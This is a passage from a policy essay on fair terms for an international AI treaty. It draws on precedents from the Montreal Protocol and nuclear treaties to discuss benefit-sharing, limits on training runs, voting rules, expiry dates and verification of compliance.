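| Computing time in a monitored data centre | Yes, if monitoring fails | At once |
| Chips to keep | Yes | Hardly ever |
| A model's weights | Yes, if the model is dangerous | No |

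Offers that the giver can withdraw are safer for everyone else but worth less to the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around a promised benefit may be more vulnerable after losing it than if it had never had it, and that powerful states could threaten withdrawal to extract other concessions. After the American order of June 2026 shut off two Anthropic models worldwide, a foreign government would be foolish to ignore the risk of losing access. A reasonable compromise would be a data centre in a neutral country, which a joint body could disconnect only for breaches listed in the treaty.

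Benefit-sharing also affects how safely developers race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a similar result. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and the follower values the leader's safe victory at half its own, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without provoking the follower, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a share of the profits raises the follower's value for the leader's victory from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the leader shares technology instead and its lead shrinks to 0.05, it can choose at most 0.1, and that chance rises to 90%.

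This doesn't prove that leaders should offer money rather than computing, because the model has a single winner and no agreed limits. Once a verified ceiling is in place, helping a follower reach it is much less dangerous. Leaders should therefore share computing only after the ceiling is working, but they can offer money or safety research before then.

Safety research is probably the easiest thing to share. The Center for American Progress recommended that the United States and China publish their latest work on alignment and control, and thought the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent from space, where the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China because a collision would hurt both. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work could advance capabilities,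 expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities for harm.

### Limits on the leaders

Developing countries could trust the Montreal bargain partly because the rich members had to act first and by fixed dates. Under the London text, developed countries had to halve their CFC use by 1995, cut it by 85% by 1997 and end it by 2000. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament had no dates, and India was still complaining about it thirty years later.

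China has asked for something similar in AI. In a late August 2026 post, the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. The sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center thought the second condition was mostly met, because Washington had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open models. That seems too generous, because the US government had not published its framework for reviewing models. Publishing it would require little of Washington and would show whether Beijing meant what it said.

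The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California sets the firmest limits on leaders. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research into better training methods. The ban would apply to American and Chinese developers alike, and Scher and colleagues admit that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead".

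It might not cede all of it. The draft is meant to keep existing models in use, and it allows up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on them. So a company that had already trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations could apparently go on selling and improving it, while a follower could never train one above 10<sup>24</sup>. Better methods would narrow the gap, but the draft also restricts research into those. That would be especially hard on laboratories short of chips, which compete mainly through efficient methods. The draft may be justified on safety grounds, because its designers think superintelligence could kill everyone and don't know where the danger begins. But followers could fairly ask for the use of the leaders' older models, or a share of the income from them, for as long as the ban lasts.

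### Votes and expiry dates

Fourteen countries ran the ozone fund, seven developing and seven developed. If they couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority that included a majority of each group. When all fourteen voted, that meant ten votes, with at least four from each group, so the seven developed countries couldn't pass anything with the support of only three developing ones.

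Scher and colleagues would give far less influence to trailing states. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the head of the treaty's technical body and set policy. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could join the council's discussions by invitation. Scher and colleagues reason that fewer vetoes make it easier to amend the rules quickly, and that these two countries' participation matters most. Both points are true, but neither explains why Brazil or France should have no vote on who gets computing time or how much a test costs.

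Speed and fairness needn't conflict here. The draft lets the head of the technical body tighten some limits at once for 30 days when delay would be dangerous. A treaty could keep that emergency power and require Montreal's double majority for any tightening that lasts longer.

An international testing body also needs staff whom both sides trust. Aguirre's plan includes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Signatories would get technical help with their AI systems, while export controls would keep the best hardware from everyone else. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that such an agency may struggle to recruit good engineers if its only job is policing. Giving the agency useful research would help it recruit, and would let engineers from trailing countries learn by working there.

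The 1995 extension of the nuclear treaty shows why expiry dates matter to latecomers. Non-nuclear members could refuse to renew the treaty while it had an end date, but could only complain once it was extended indefinitely. Scher and colleagues propose no fixed end for their ban, which they say might last decades. They want it to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on methods that work. Because the council would act only by consensus, either superpower could keep the ban in place for everyone even if the other wanted to lift it.

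If a ban on large training runs had a short, known expiry date, developers would prepare their next runs in advance and start them all at once when it ended. It would be better to raise the ceiling on training runs in small steps unless a double majority voted to hold it. Rules on testing dangerous models should not expire, since they don't keep anyone in their current position.

### Checking missiles, chemicals and training runs

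Fair terms do little good if members can't tell whether the others are keeping them. A developer that stops while its rival secretly continues is worse off than under an openly unfair deal, because it doesn't know it needs to respond. Compliance is harder to check for AI than for missiles or CFCs.

| | Missiles | CFCs | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Missiles and launchers | Tonnes made and traded | Chips and the operations they perform |
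| What outsiders can see | Silos and bases, by satellite | Gas in the atmosphere | Large data centres and their power use |
| What they can miss | Warheads in storage | Illegal plants, for a time | Small sites and better training methods |

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Missiles take years to develop and are easy to recognize. CFC factories are easier to hide, but their emissions can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and the next year others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The violations had gone unnoticed for several years, but the ozone layer could withstand the delay.

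A training run leaves no such trace in the air. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors where the chips are. Their draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need about four years to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the rule works well at first. But if the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then three years later the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight weeks.

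That is why the draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such restrictions, and notes that progress through data and algorithms would continue if a treaty controlled only computing. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this conceivable. But researchers can keep ideas in their heads, and inspectors who question a rival's best researchers will learn things worth stealing. Trailing developers should insist that inspectors come from several countries and examine the leaders just as closely.

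A rule about testing before release is easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can test the model again once it is public.

### An offer without a fairness excuse

These cases suggest what the leaders would have to offer before they could fairly dismiss a complaint about terms. Everyone would face the same ceiling on capability, which would also cover models that the leaders keep for internal use. The leaders would stop at the ceiling first, and followers could continue until they reached it. Followers, including Chinese laboratories, would get enough monitored computing to reach the ceiling, although the US government could still withhold chips beyond that amount for military reasons. A fund would pay the extra costs of compliance for those who couldn't afford them. Followers as a group would have to agree to any lasting change in the rules, and the ceiling would rise on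 a schedule unless the leaders and the followers both voted to hold it.

If the leaders failed to deliver the computing or money, a follower's duty to stay under the ceiling would be suspended until the members had reviewed the case. That is riskier than Montreal's version, because a few months above the ceiling might be enough to cause harm. The review would therefore have to finish within weeks, and the follower would still have to pass safety tests before releasing anything.

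A trailing developer that refused this offer could no longer object that it was giving up too much, that it had no voice or that the deal would keep it in second place. It might still doubt that inspectors would catch cheating, in which case it should say what inspection would satisfy it. It might also think the danger too small to justify any ceiling, but that is a disagreement about risk rather than about the terms.

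No government or laboratory has publicly made an offer like this, and negotiating one could take years. A more modest offer could come much sooner. The leading companies and their governments could open their tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks to every developer for free. They would commit to a deadline for results and hold their own models to the same pass mark. Testers from several countries would run the tests and keep trade secrets confidential. An open-weight developer could meet the pass mark by any method that worked, and any developer could fix a model that failed and submit it again. Testing would delay a follower by a few weeks without reducing its chance to catch up. If it refused and released a dangerous model anyway, it could not use unfairness as an excuse, however unfair the leaders' other proposals might be.
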